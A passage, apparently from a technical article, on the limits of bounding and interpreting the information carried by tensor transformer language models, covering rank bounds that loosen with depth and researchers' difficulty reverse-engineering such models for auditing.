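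The layer-by-layer method does not give the exact rank, because it returns one inner product between two whole networks and does not separate the inputs before a cut from those after it. The upper limit on the rank also loosens quickly with depth, because each added attention layer multiplies the degree by 5. With twelve layers of the same width, the degree is 5¹¹, about 49 million, and the products of the first layer's state alone allow 2.4 million bits. That state has 4.2 million bits at 16 bits per number, so the rank limit has lost most of its advantage at a depth still modest for a language model.

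Even the 83 bits apply only to the small model's output scores before the softmax, so they do not limit what its text can reveal. A developer who wanted to certify a tensor transformer's text would have to go back to counting state bits.

Analysing the weights could still show an auditor what a model does with the information it carries. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting a change than at finding the components responsible. The researcher who trained the 500-million-parameter models is more pessimistic, and says that even toy tasks in tensor networks are still very hard to reverse-engineer, despite the mathematical advantages. Standard ways of splitting up a tensor have not reliably produced parts with a clear meaning. The researcher cannot yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2 (about 124 million parameters),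 and so does not present these models as a safe alternative to ordinary ones.
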